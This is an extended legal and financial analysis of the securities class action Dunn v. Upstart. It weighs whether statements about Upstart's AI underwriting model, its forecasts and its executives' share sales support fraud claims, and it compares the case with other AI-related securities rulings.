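Dunn has to show that particular statements were false or misleading when the executives made them, not just that later results disappointed. In *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc* (2026), Dunn's lawyers list the challenged statements over eleven paragraphs and then give the same reasons for all of them. They say Model 22 frequently overreacted, so it was less accurate than the executives claimed and was already reducing revenue. Those reasons fit some of the statements much better than others.

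In Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), lawyers at Alston & Bird examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related investor suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. They reported that all nine rulings dismissed the suit in whole or in part, and that the suits were no more likely to survive than the average securities case. A partial dismissal still leaves the defendant in court, and at least two of the nine rulings, in suits against General Motors and the e-commerce company GigaCloud, left important claims standing.

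Dunn's allegations are a common type. In *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), the consulting firm Charles River Associates (CRA) counted 87 AI-related suits filed from 2021 to March 2026. In 25 of them, investors alleged that the technology had limitations or had failed, and in 19 of those they also alleged that the company had exaggerated what its AI could do. CRA points out that when other alleged misstatements derive from a central one, losing the central one can change the outcome of the whole case. Dunn's complaint has this structure, with the overreaction at its centre.

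### The claims of 14 May

In the AI Day press release, Upstart said that three techniques, including dynamic macro modelling, made its underwriting more accurate than that of traditional lenders. The UMI's summer rise had not yet happened, so Dunn's best argument is that the flaw was already in the model. In November, Gu described overresponding as a side effect of models that Upstart had spent years building. If so, the model already tended to overrespond on 14 May, when Upstart said that dynamic macro modelling, the technique responsible, made the model more accurate.

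A model can overreact and still be more accurate than its competitors. Suppose a downturn raises the default rate from 10% to 12%. A slow model that still predicts 10% is off by two points, while one that predicts 13% is off by only one. If the warning signs prove false and defaults stay at 10%, the slow model is more accurate. To show that the comparison with traditional lenders was false, Dunn would need to know how those lenders' models performed over the same period, which the complaint doesn't address.

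Part of the case against General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary, failed because of a similar gap. Investors challenged several descriptions of Cruise's cars, including the claim that they were "safer than a human driver". They alleged that the cars drove erratically and had trouble recognising children. They calculated that if everyone drove as badly, cars would hit children more than 27 times a day. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed this part of the suit because the investors had given no comparable facts about human drivers, according to FindLaw's copy of *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

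Kumar drew on *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a 2024 ruling from the district where Dunn sued. The investors in that case said Tesla had exaggerated its cars' ability to drive without human intervention. The judge dismissed the suit because the investors offered no specific facts from the time showing that the cars could not complete such drives. They cited a former employee who said Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the claims were exaggerated, but the judge found this too vague. The judge also held that safety problems did not make it false to call the technology safer than ordinary human driving.

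In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal of what was evidently the same case. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, report that Elon Musk's exact wording decided the safety issue. He had said that people could drive more safely with the system's help, not that the system drove better than people.

In 2023, the Ohio judge did let investors sue over Upstart's claims to outperform traditional models, but by then loans made through Upstart had performed much worse than its model predicted. Dunn has no such record for Model 22, which was about a week old on AI Day. There is also no sign that the model was holding back lending that spring, since the conversion rate rose in the second quarter. A week of use seems too short to show that a model had "frequently overreacted", unless Upstart's own tests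 had revealed the problem before the launch.

Several other AI Day remarks are probably too vague to support a claim. Rapport called Upstart a "category of one", and the press release credited Datta with showing the "resilience" of its business model. In February 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts, who sits in the same district as Donato, ruled on similar language from Five9, a call-centre software company. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Denies In Part Motion To Dismiss* (2026) reports that he treated praise of the company's "leadership in AI" as puffery.

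Companies still can't say whatever they like about AI. Defence lawyers at Akerman, writing in Law360, distinguish general praise from concrete statements that someone could prove wrong, such as a stated gain in efficiency. In a 2026 fraud case, Delaware's top business judge refused to excuse false claims about AI as puffery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). But that case was about whether a company had lured investors by presenting its AI as a working product, and nobody disputes that Model 22 is a working product.

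The slide's claim that model accuracy "drives more approvals" is harder to dismiss as puffery, because it came with charts comparing approval rates, which can be checked. But the complaint doesn't allege that any of those rates was wrong.

### The accuracy and conversion figures of 5 August

The August figures are much more specific. Gu said that Model 22 had raised Upstart's advantage in separation accuracy to 171.2%, and Girouard said that model improvements had helped raise conversion from 19% to 24%. Courts do not treat numbers like these as puffery. But the figures were for the quarter that ended on 30 June, before conversion fell, and the complaint does not allege that Upstart miscalculated them. Upstart has since changed how it counts conversion and now gives a lower rate for that quarter, but that does not make the original figure false.

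The Cruise case is an example of a successful challenge to a technical claim. Executives had said the cars had "Level 4" autonomy. The engineering standard that defines this term requires a Level 4 system to do all of the driving in the conditions it is designed for, and to bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that the cars often stalled in traffic, that workers had to retrieve them, and that remote operators took over the driving 2% to 4% of the time. Kumar held that these facts, if true, contradicted specific requirements of the standard.

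She rejected the investors' claim that "fully driverless" was false, because GM had repeatedly explained that it meant the car had no safety driver, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators. But she let investors challenge a former Cruise chief executive's statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", because a reasonable investor could take it to mean that no human was involved.

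Pao and colleagues, who work at Cooley, the firm apparently defending against Dunn's suit, instead think technical claims are more likely to survive a motion to dismiss because judges feel unable to assess them so early in a case. The General Motors opinion gives this limited support. Kumar left some technical questions for later, but she first went through the standard's requirements and matched them with alleged facts. The statement about "the loop" survived too, and it was in plain English.

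By that approach, Dunn would need facts that contradicted the 171.2% figure. The complaint alleges no such facts, for example that Upstart tested Model 22 on loans it had already used for training, or that its own later tests produced a lower score. Overreaction to the economy would not necessarily affect the score, because Gu presented it as a measure of separation, while Upstart later blamed calibration. The word "separation" could help Upstart as GM's explanations of "fully driverless" helped GM, but Upstart did not always include it. The AI Day slide referred simply to "model accuracy", which an investor could easily take to cover the whole prediction.

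One August statement looks exaggerated for another reason. Datta said that revenue from new loans had more than doubled in a year, "largely reflecting the influence of the aforementioned Model 22". But lending was already growing fast before the model launched. Even if Model 22 had caused all the growth in lending since the first quarter, it would account for only about 40% of the increase over the year.

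Dunn quotes this sentence but does not challenge it on that ground. Dunn argues instead that it misled investors because the model overreacted. The lead plaintiff could add the better argument to a longer complaint, but would still have difficulty connecting an exaggeration about second-quarter growth to a loss caused by news about the third quarter.

The remaining August statements add little. Girouard said that Upstart's growth was "in full bloom", which is too vague to be false. He then cited triple-digit revenue growth and an early return to profit, and the complaint does not dispute either. Girouard and Datta also certified that the quarterly report was accurate, which was false only if something in the report was false.

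### When a true statement misleads

Dunn does not have to prove that any figure was wrong, because Rule 10b-5 also covers half-truths, statements that mislead by omitting a fact needed to put them in context. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, which binds Donato, the statement must have given investors an impression that differed from reality in an important way. A company doesn't have to disclose everything about a subject it raises. In *Brody v. Transitional Hospitals* (2002), the court held that a company announcing a share buyback did not have to mention that other firms were interested in acquiring it.

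The Supreme Court explained the difference between a half-truth and silence in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for that storage. Investors said Item 303 required the company to warn them. The justices held unanimously that such an omission was not enough by itself to support their claim. They compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the same child telling them that he had dessert.

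Dunn's strongest half-truth argument may rest on Girouard's statement to investors on the August call that growth in the second quarter "was not a result of dramatic macro improvements or Fed rate decreases" and came mainly from a better model. An investor could reasonably conclude that Upstart's growth no longer depended much on the economy. But growth still depended on the economy because the model reduced approvals whenever it detected economic trouble.

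The broader version of this argument is that anyone who praised the model's accuracy had to explain how strongly it could react to the economy. The narrower version is that Upstart had to disclose that the model was cutting approvals, if it was already doing so by 5 August. The narrower version is much stronger, because an investor who heard that better models had raised conversion would have a seriously mistaken picture if the same models were now lowering it.

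Upstart's best answer to the broader version is that investors already knew, because its executives had spent months advertising how fast the model responded to the economy. In a similar dispute, *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California dismissed a suit against GitLab, a platform for software developers. The investor alleged that GitLab had overstated its AI features, customers' enthusiasm for them, its ability to compete and the likely benefits of a price increase.

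Judge Lee found that former employees had criticised the AI features only in general terms, without naming one that failed to work as described. At the hearing, the investor argued that GitLab's claims about the availability of its features were misleading even if literally true, because some security-conscious customers kept their software disconnected from the internet and could not use the features. Lee rejected this argument because GitLab had already disclosed that many of its features ran in its own cloud. Lee allowed the investor to file again, but by January 2026 the investor had agreed to drop the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Shareholder Drops Suit Against Executives Over AI Demand* (2026).

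The comparison helps Upstart only up to a point. GitLab had disclosed the limitation that the investor complained about, whereas Upstart had disclosed that its model was fast and presented this as a strength. An investor who knows that a model reacts quickly does not necessarily know that it sometimes overreacts. Even so, a company may be able to leave out a general tendency to overreact slightly, at least until it noticeably affects the business.

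*Macquarie* affects Dunn's Item 303 allegation more directly. The complaint does not connect that allegation to a particular statement, so on its own the allegation fails. It would probably have failed in California even before *Macquarie*, because the Ninth Circuit held in a 2014 case against the chipmaker Nvidia that breaking Item 303 does not automatically amount to fraud.

The rule can still help Dunn indirectly. Because investors know that a quarterly report must describe important trends, they could take Upstart's sentence about technology raising its conversion rate to mean that the company knew of no problem. But Upstart's refusal in August to give separate approval and acceptance rates looks like plain silence, because the analyst who asked for them knew that he had not received them.

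The justices also declined to decide in *Macquarie* whether silence could support a claim under the other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes. Dunn alleges such a scheme but gives few facts to support it.

### The published index and the risk warnings

Upstart also published the UMI, and Girouard suggested in November that anyone following it would have seen the summer rise. On the August call, Datta said the index was around 1.5, the top of the range that the company's forecast assumed. In an efficient market the share price should reflect public information like this, so investors would have difficulty arguing that Upstart hid the state of the economy.

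But the index does not show how the model is responding to the economy. At the same reading of 1.5, one lender might refuse twice as many extra applicants as another. The readings also arrived after a delay, so the index was little help to someone judging on 5 August whether the model had just become stricter.

Upstart had warned in general terms that its results depended on how well its models reflected economic conditions. Such a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in 2023 to Facebook, which had warned that third parties might misuse its users' data when the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling, which left the decision in place.

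Investors still need facts showing that the risk had materialised by the date of the warning. The GitLab investor had none, and the investors suing Five9 also failed on this point, either because the risks had not yet materialised or because the warnings did not identify a specific risk.

Whether Upstart's risk warning was false would depend on what had happened to approvals by 5 August. The model constantly adjusts to new data, so a small dip in July might have been normal. But if staff had already traced a large fall to the model, the warning would have presented an existing problem as only a possibility. Dunn's complaint does not list the risk warnings among the allegedly false statements. The lead plaintiff could add them, but would need evidence about July that the complaint lacks.

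### The forecast of 5 August

The August forecast gives Dunn the best chance of proving that Upstart misled investors, because the company issued it 36 days into the quarter that fell short. But the law also protects it more than Upstart's other statements. The 1995 Act created a safe harbor so that companies could publish forecasts without facing a fraud claim each time one proved wrong. A forecast is protected if it came with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. In the Ninth Circuit, meaningful warnings could in principle protect even a forecast that the speaker did not believe. A speaker who gives a forecast aloud, as on a results call, can refer listeners to a written document for the detailed warnings.

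Upstart's revenue guidance clearly counts as forward-looking, and so do the assumptions behind it, such as a stable UMI. Its warnings look at least as specific as those that Lee accepted as sufficient in the GitLab case, where the company had said that its assumptions "could prove inaccurate or incorrect" and listed risks such as losing customers. In a 2025 case from the same district, investors sued Vicor, a supplier of power components, over its statements about an expected deal with a major customer for an AI-related product. The judge dismissed the claims partly because Vicor had expressed expectations and had not promised that the deal would happen.

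The safe harbor does not cover statements about the present or the past, even when they appear alongside a forecast. In *Quality Systems* (2017), executives at a medical software company described their current sales pipeline as strong while forecasting growth. The Ninth Circuit examined the description of the pipeline separately from the forecast and held that the description was unprotected. If a company misdescribes its present position, general warnings about the future may not be meaningful, because investors lack the facts they need to judge the risk.

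Dunn could try to use this rule against Datta's remark that Upstart had "relatively direct line of sight" into what would drive the third quarter, since the remark concerns the present. But it would be false only if Datta lacked such a view, and Dunn argues the opposite, that executives could see the problem coming. Datta's comment that he felt "very confident" is an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts about its basis that a listener would expect to hear. A sharp drop in approvals during July would be such a fact.

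Public figures cannot show whether there was one. Conversion averaged 20.6% over the whole third quarter, down from 23.9% in the second. If rate requests arrived at a steady pace, the average up to 5 August fixes what the average must have been for the remaining 56 days:

| Average conversion, 1 July to 5 August | Average conversion, 6 August to 30 September |
|---|---|
| 23.9% (no fall yet) | 18.5% |
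| 22.0% | 19.7% |
| 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 19.0% | 21.6% |

In the first case, Upstart issued its forecast before anything had gone wrong, and conversion then dropped by more than five points. In the last case, conversion had already fallen back to its pre-Model 22 level when Upstart issued the forecast, which would be very hard to justify. Some of the fall probably came before 5 August, because Gu said the model was more conservative in "earlier parts of the quarter". But a fall of a point or two over five weeks could have looked like normal variation, particularly because Upstart's conversion rate also moved with its marketing.

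Dunn would also have to find out what conversion rate the forecast assumed. If Upstart had already allowed for a fall to 21%, then seeing 22% in early August would have been no reason to lower the forecast. Upstart said it expected further improvements to raise conversion, which suggests that it had not allowed for a large fall. Third-quarter revenue was only about 1% below the forecast, so it is difficult to call the revenue forecast unreliable. The 6% shortfall in fees is better evidence of unreliability, because the model affects fees most directly.

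The Five9 ruling comes closest to Dunn's case. In February 2024, Five9 forecast 16% revenue growth for the year. It repeated the forecast in June, then cut it to 12.2% in August, and its share price fell. Pitts held that the investors had not shown that the February forecast was false or misleading when Five9 issued it, but had adequately alleged that the June statements were.

The difference was the evidence of what had happened inside Five9 in between. Former employees said the chief executive admitted in April to "significant underperformance" against projections and acknowledged in May that the business was struggling. The investors also pointed to budget cuts, a hiring freeze and internal data. Pitts concluded it was plausible that Five9 had told investors it was on track while recognising internally that it was falling short.

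The judge also allowed a claim over Five9's statements that the economy was affecting only its existing customers. The chief executive had allegedly said inside the company that the economy was also hurting sales to new customers. This part of the ruling could help Dunn challenge Girouard's August remarks about growth and the economy, but only with similar evidence from inside Upstart.

The same argument could also be made against Upstart's August guidance, which raised the company's annual forecast for fees by $70 million instead of just repeating it. But Five9's investors had accounts of what management had said before the company repeated its forecast. Dunn has only what Upstart's executives said publicly three months after the guidance, when they said the model had tightened during the quarter but not how much it had tightened by 5 August.

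## Did executives know, and did the disclosure cause the loss?

Dunn must show scienter, a culpable state of mind, as well as a misleading statement. Recklessness is enough for most statements, but in the Ninth Circuit the risk of misleading investors has to be so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. For the forecast of 5 August, Dunn must show that the speaker actually knew it was misleading.

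### The test in *Tellabs*

In 1995, Congress required investors to plead facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter but did not define "strong". Appeals courts interpreted the requirement differently, and a Harvard Law Review article, *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), described the result as "disarray". The Supreme Court settled the question in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), a suit by investors who said that a maker of network equipment had misled them about demand for its products. The appeals court in Chicago had asked only whether a reasonable person could infer intent from the alleged facts. The justices rejected that test 8–1, according to the law firm Wiley's *The Supreme Court Rejects the Seventh Circuit's Lenient Standard*. They required an inference of fraud that is "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" of innocent intent.

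A judge applying this test considers the alleged facts together and compares the explanations for them. A tie goes to the investor. Investors don't need a confession, and they can succeed without showing a financial motive, although a motive helps. The judge can also read the documents that a complaint relies on, so Donato can consider the whole November call and not just the passages that Dunn's lawyers quote. (The Chicago court applied the stricter test to Tellabs in 2008 and let the investors proceed anyway.)

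### Two accounts of the August forecast

Dunn says executives saw approvals fall in July and still raised the forecast. The innocent explanation is that they misjudged how far a cautious period would go. Both explanations fit the main public facts.

| What happened | If executives knew | If executives misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart raised its annual fee forecast by $70 million on 5 August | They hid falling approvals behind a strong second quarter | They took any early dip for ordinary variation |
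| Datta said that day that the UMI was around 1.5, the top of the range the forecast assumed | He knew the forecast had no room for a further rise | He disclosed the reading and expected it to hold |
| Third-quarter fees came in 6% below the forecast | Much of the shortfall was already visible on 5 August | Most of it developed later |
| Executives described the overreaction on 4 November | They could no longer conceal it | They explained it when they reported the quarter |

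Dunn's account does not easily explain what the executives stood to gain. They would have known that the third-quarter results, due in three months, would expose them. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar theory in *Nguyen v. Endologix* (2020), where investors alleged that a company had promised US approval of a medical device even though its executives knew approval would not come on time. The court saw little sense in making a promise that the regulator would soon prove false.

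But executives sometimes gamble that a problem will go away, and this one partly did. The index had fallen back by November. If it had fallen a month or two earlier, Upstart might have met its forecast and avoided the lawsuit.

Rough arithmetic gives the innocent account some support. Upstart received 2.08 million rate requests in the third quarter. At that quarter's average loan size and fee rate, a conversion rate of about 22.1% would have produced the $275 million in fees it had forecast. If conversion had averaged 22% up to 5 August, executives would have seen a drop of almost two points since the second quarter, but they could still have believed in the forecast if they also saw requests surging.

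A third possibility, between the two accounts, is that executives knew approvals had dipped, sincerely expected them to recover and said nothing. A challenge to the forecast would then fail because they believed it. Dunn could still argue that they were deliberately reckless in saying better models had raised conversion while those same models were lowering it. The statement about conversion concerned the present, so challenging it requires less proof of knowledge than challenging the forecast.

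On the public facts, misjudgment seems the better explanation of the forecast, because it accounts for everything that happened without assuming that executives attempted a scheme that was bound to fail. Internal approval figures for July could easily change that conclusion.

### "Knowingly making a choice"

Dunn's best evidence that executives knew is an answer Gu gave about marketing on the November call. Peter Christiansen of Citi had asked whether the extra applications were of the same quality as before. Gu attributed much of the fall in conversion to caution, saying Upstart had been "knowingly making a choice with our model" to approve loans slightly more strictly "in earlier parts of the quarter".

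Upstart's transcript shows that Gu introduced the explanation with "as we already said", words that Dunn's lawyers replace with an ellipsis. The omission matters because nobody on the call had yet described a decision by staff to tighten lending. Girouard had said that the models responded to economic signals, Gu had said that the system's speed "led the model to tighten", and Datta had praised Upstart's discipline in following its models even when they leaned towards moderation. If Gu was repeating any of this, the "choice" was the standing decision to build a fast model and follow its recommendations.

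Other remarks on the call fit that reading. Girouard described the model's conservative spell as "a feature, not a bug", and Gu said Upstart had "intentionally built" the system to respond faster than traditional measures of credit. Dunn's lawyers come close to accepting that reading. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* calls the overresponsiveness "a feature of the model" that Girouard and Gu both maintained was intentional, in the same paragraph that relies on Gu's remark.

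Gu's wording suggests the opposite. A permanent design would not apply only in "earlier parts of the quarter", and "knowingly making a choice" is an odd description of software behaving as it always does. Datta also said that Upstart wanted to watch the improvement in the index "bake" before relying on it, which suggests that staff have some say in how quickly the model relaxes. Gu added that the company had improved its calibration methods "since the start of Q3". Someone must have noticed the unwanted swings before engineers began reducing them, and if that happened in July, the emails about it would be among the first documents Dunn's lawyers should request.

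A decision to tighten made in July would be damaging to Upstart, because executives would have known about it when they issued the forecast, and leaving out its cost would support an inference of fraud. But they could also have included the cost in the forecast and underestimated it. A decision made after 5 August would help Upstart, because the forecast would have been honest when Datta gave it, and companies generally have no duty to update a forecast that later events undermine.

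If Gu was describing the model's standing design, the remark shows that executives knew the model could tighten by itself, but not that they knew by 5 August that it had done so. Dunn would need separate evidence that someone was watching approvals fall.

The design reading seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of the phrase "as we already said". Either way, the remark is mostly evidence about Gu's state of mind. But Datta presented the forecast, and the Ninth Circuit generally requires facts about the state of mind of the person who made the statement.

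### What executives must have been watching

Dunn's lawyers try to fill that gap by arguing that the executives were "undoubtedly laser-focused" on Model 22. They are relying on the core-operations doctrine, which lets a court infer that senior managers know the important facts about the main part of their business.

The Ninth Circuit set out the doctrine in *South Ferry v. Killinger* (2008), a suit over what the bank Washington Mutual had told investors about managing interest-rate risk. Courts can always consider managers' positions, along with other allegations, in deciding whether they knew a fact. Their positions can be enough on their own if the complaint gives details suggesting that they actually had access to the information. In rare cases, those details are unnecessary because the fact is so prominent that it would be "absurd" to suggest the managers did not know it. In *Berson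 v. Applied Signal* (2008), for example, customers had ordered a military contractor to stop work on contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and the court did not believe that its executives could have missed that.

The doctrine usually fails when investors argue only that executives must have known about a product's problems because the product mattered. In a 2014 case against Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots, the Ninth Circuit looked for admissions that executives monitored the relevant data, or for witnesses who had told them about it. The court found that general attendance at meetings was not enough.

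Upstart is a better candidate than most companies because its model makes nearly all of the lending decisions and one point of conversion was worth more than $10 million in quarterly fees. Gu also came close to the kind of admission the court wanted when he said in November that calibration was a metric "that we track very closely". It is hard to believe that on 5 August he and Datta did not know roughly what the conversion rate had been in July.

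But executives could have known the rate without knowing that the model was overreacting. A dashboard could have shown approvals falling and expected defaults rising, but those figures would look the same whether or not the danger was real. Upstart could confirm a false alarm only later, when borrowers kept paying or the index fell back. The doctrine therefore supports Dunn's narrower claim, that executives knew the model was cutting approvals, much better than the claim that they knew the cuts were a mistake.

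It also helps less against Rapport, whose only challenged remarks came on AI Day, before any sign of a fall.

### The share sales

Courts in the Ninth Circuit treat share sales as evidence of scienter only when they are unusual or suspicious. They look at how much of their stock the executive sold, whether the timing took advantage of inside information, and whether the sales departed from past practice. They also give weight to a Rule 10b5-1 plan, in which an executive sets the terms of future trades while having no important nonpublic information.

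Executives report their trades to the SEC on Form 4, normally within two business days. The SEC's *Form 4* (2025) for Gu's sale of 2 September, for instance, was filed on 4 September. Several websites carry copies of the forms, which contain much of what the complaint leaves out.

| Seller | Sales in the class period | Reason given on the form | Share of holding sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girouard | 41,667 shares on each of 11 June, 20 June, 15 July and 15 August, and evidently one more such block | Plan adopted 29 August 2024 (form for 15 August) | about 2% |
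| Datta | 13,512 shares on 20 May and 13,473 on 20 August | Tax on vesting shares | about 8% |
| Gu | 5,000 shares on 2 September | Plan adopted 21 May 2025 | under 0.5% |

Girouard's sales are the largest and look the most routine. MarketBeat, a stock-market website, lists two sales in June and one in July, each of 41,667 shares. The complaint's total of 208,335 shares is exactly five times that. According to OPI Insider (2025), a site that tracks such filings, Girouard made the August sale under a plan adopted more than eight months before Model 22 launched. The identical amounts suggest that the other sales came from the same plan.

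Girouard's class-period sales together came to about 2% of his direct and indirect holdings. MarketBeat described one of the sales as a 44% cut in his ownership, but that figure evidently counts only shares in his own name. PortfolioSavvy's *Dave Girouard* (2025), a copy of a February filing, shows 52,614 such shares. Adding the 41,667 that he acquired by exercising options and immediately sold gives 94,281, of which 41,667 is 44%. The same filing lists more than 9.8 million other shares that he held indirectly.

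The timing does not look suspicious either. Girouard got his best price, about $75, on 15 July, three weeks before the forecast that Dunn challenges. By 15 August the shares were selling for around $63, even though Upstart had just raised its guidance. An executive who knows when a plan will sell shares can still time good news around the sales, and the June sales came about a month after AI Day. But that timing is weak evidence, because companies publish good news all year.

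Girouard's past practice is harder to judge. He sold 4,524 shares at about $79 on 20 February 2025, but a proper comparison would cover all his sales in a period as long as the class period. If he had already been selling similar blocks under the 2024 plan, the later sales would look ordinary.

Upstart's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports that Girouard also adopted a new plan on 8 September 2025 to sell up to 1,576,000 shares if the price reached certain targets. The SEC requires officers to wait at least 90 days before trading under a new plan, so Girouard could not have sold any shares under it until December, after the next results had revealed the bad news. The plan would therefore have been a poor way to profit from hiding that news. It could still cause Girouard some difficulty, because officers must certify when they adopt a plan that they have no important undisclosed information, and the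 summer tightening was well under way by 8 September.

Datta's two sales add up to the complaint's total. PortfolioSavvy's *Sanjay Datta* (2025) attributes the May sale to tax due when shares from his pay vested, and PortfolioSavvy's copy of the August form gives the same reason. Courts usually give such sales little weight because the vesting schedule sets the date. The May sale price, $46.97, was also only 73 cents above the closing price just before the November results.

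Gu adopted his plan a week into the class period, so it offers less protection than Girouard's, but he sold very few shares. He still owned about 1.1 million afterwards, according to Arkolith (2025), another site that republishes the forms. On 11 November, a week after the bad results, he bought 100,000 shares for about $3.9 million, according to Arkolith's copy of a later filing. Officers must hand over any profit from selling and buying their company's shares within six months, and OPI Insider reports that Gu paid Upstart $148,255. That is $29.65 for each share he sold in September, nearly the whole difference between his selling and buying prices.

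The purchase does not prove what Gu knew in August, but it fits poorly with a theory that he was trying to cash out. *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he and Girouard bought again in late 2026. Those purchases are too late to be much evidence about 2025.

The sales therefore add very little to the inference of fraud, and Girouard's plan and Datta's tax payments may weaken it. Dunn's lawyers do not mention a possible corporate motive, which is that a high share price helps a company get good terms on convertible notes. Upstart's quarterly report lists an agreement for new convertible notes that pay no interest, dated 14 August 2025, nine days after Upstart raised its forecast. The Ninth Circuit does not usually infer fraud from a company's ordinary wish to raise money cheaply, but the date of the agreement is more suggestive than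 anything in the executives' own trading.

### What *Dura* requires

Dunn must also prove loss causation. In *Dura v. Broudo* (2005), investors said that a drug company had exaggerated the prospects of an asthma inhaler. The Ninth Circuit let them sue on the ground that the false statements had made them pay too much, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. A person who pays an inflated price has lost nothing at that moment, because the share can be resold at the same price. The loss comes later, if the price falls because of what the company concealed. A price can also fall for other reasons, such as a weaker economy or unrelated news about the company.

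Investors can show that a fraud caused their loss even if the company never admits to it. In a 2018 case against First Solar, investors alleged that the company had hidden defects in its solar panels and that the costs later appeared in disappointing results. The Ninth Circuit held that investors could recover if the facts behind the fraud caused the share price to fall, even if the market never learned of the fraud.

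Dunn can similarly argue that the model overreacted, so Upstart approved fewer people and earned less in fees, and that the shares fell when investors learned this. Girouard's remark that the model's caution was the dominant cause of the lower conversion rate supports the middle of that argument. So does a note quoted by American Banker, in which John Hecht of Jefferies wrote that "slowing momentum" in the results was "driven by a more selective model".

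Dunn's lawyers also quote Goldman Sachs on "the limited forward visibility in the model", but analysts often say "model" when they mean a company's business model, so the comment may not be about Upstart's AI.

### How much of the $4.49 counts

A market-wide decline is the easiest alternative explanation to test. Experts estimate how much the share price would have changed without news about the company, given the market's movement, and subtract that from the actual change. The main US indexes rose slightly on 5 November 2025, so the market does not explain the fall. If Upstart's shares would otherwise have risen by 1%, the news cost shareholders about $4.95 a share rather than $4.49.

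Separating the model's effect on the loss from that of the weak forecast is much harder, because Upstart disclosed both within about an hour of each other and the weak forecast partly resulted from the model's behaviour. Only the part of the forecast cut that came from the model's overreaction can count towards Dunn's loss.

Some of the rest of the loss has identifiable causes. Upstart planned to charge lower fees in the fourth quarter to attract more loans and repeat business. It forecast a contribution margin of 53%, down from 57%. Based on the fee figures, contribution profit would fall from about $148 million to $139 million, although fee revenue would rise slightly. Investors had reason to dislike that even if the model had worked perfectly. Faster repayment had also led the model to raise interest rates, and Upstart was still holding about $1.2 billion of loans while it negotiated with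 buyers.

The holiday slowdown, which Datta also mentioned, is a weaker explanation for the price fall. It happens every year, so analysts, and Upstart in its August forecast, should already have allowed for it. Profit also beat the company's guidance, and that good news may have offset part of the fall, so the bad news may have lowered the price by more than the overall drop.

Investors learned all of this on the same evening, so no one can tell from the share price how much each item mattered. Experts would have to estimate the effects from analysts' valuations, and each side's experts would probably reach very different answers.

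### Damages follow the inflation

Investors could not recover all their losses even from the part of the fall that the model caused. Damages in these cases are based on the inflation, meaning the extra amount that investors paid because they did not know the truth. Under Dunn's narrower theory, Upstart concealed whatever the model had done to approvals by 5 August. It could not have concealed a tightening that happened later that month.

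If experts attribute $3 of the fall to the model and find that a third of its effect had appeared by 5 August, the inflation would be about $1 a share. If Dunn could prove that Upstart also concealed on AI Day that the model tends to overreact, the inflation would have begun on 14 May. It would probably still be less than $3, because investors react less to the possibility of a bad quarter than to an actual one. The table uses an assumed inflation of $1 a share in both cases.

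| Investor | Fall in price | Recoverable if inflation began on 5 August | Recoverable if it began on 14 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on 15 July at about $75 and held past 5 November | about $33 | nothing | $1 |
| Bought on 15 August at about $63 and held past 5 November | about $21 | $1 | $1 |
| Bought on 15 August at about $63 and sold on 4 November at about $46 | about $17 | nothing | nothing |

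The last investor lost a lot of money but sold while the price was still inflated, so they got back whatever the concealment had added to the price. Most of the other two investors' losses also came before the November results. Nobody can recover those losses unless Dunn identifies an earlier disclosure that revealed part of the truth.

The 1995 Act also caps what an investor who still holds the shares can recover at the difference between the purchase price and the average closing price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If that average were $45, someone who paid $46.97 in May could recover at most $1.97 a share, however inflated the purchase price had been. The cap could matter here because the shares later rose back to as much as $52.10, according to Ehsan, although that peak may have come after the 90 days ended.

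If the whole $4.49 was inflation, damages would be $4.49 million for every million shares that class members bought during the class period and still held when the results came out. If inflation was only $1 a share, damages would be $1 million.

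## Upstart's model and results from November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025, Gu told investors that new calibration techniques should roughly halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion. Upstart has since published enough quarterly figures to roughly check this prediction, although it has changed how it calculates both conversion and the UMI.

### Conversion since the promise

In its February results release, Upstart (2026) gave conversion rates under its new definition for the fourth quarter and all of 2025. It later gave them for the second quarter and first half of both 2025 and 2026. The rates marked "about" are calculated from those figures and the number of loans.

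| Quarter | Conversion, as first reported | Conversion, new definition | UMI, as Upstart described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 19% | about 17.4% | 1.4 to 1.5 for much of 2025 |
| Q2 2025 | 23.9% | 21.0% | around 1.5 in early August |
| Q3 2025 | 20.6% | about 19.4% | about 1.54 on 30 September |
| Q4 2025 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 1.35 to 1.45 from October to January |
| Q1 2026 | about 18.6% | about 18.6% | 1.4 to 1.5 in February |
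| Q2 2026 | 19.7% | 19.7% | about 1.50 on 30 June |

Under the new definition, the conversion rate fell by 1.6 percentage points in the summer of 2025 instead of 3.3. The definition adds about 215,000 rate requests to the second quarter of 2025 and about 130,000 to the third, so requests grew by 24% between the two quarters rather than by a third. The number of loans and the fees they earned are the same under either definition, so the revision doesn't reduce the revenue shortfall. It does mean that lower conversion explains less of the slow growth in lending.

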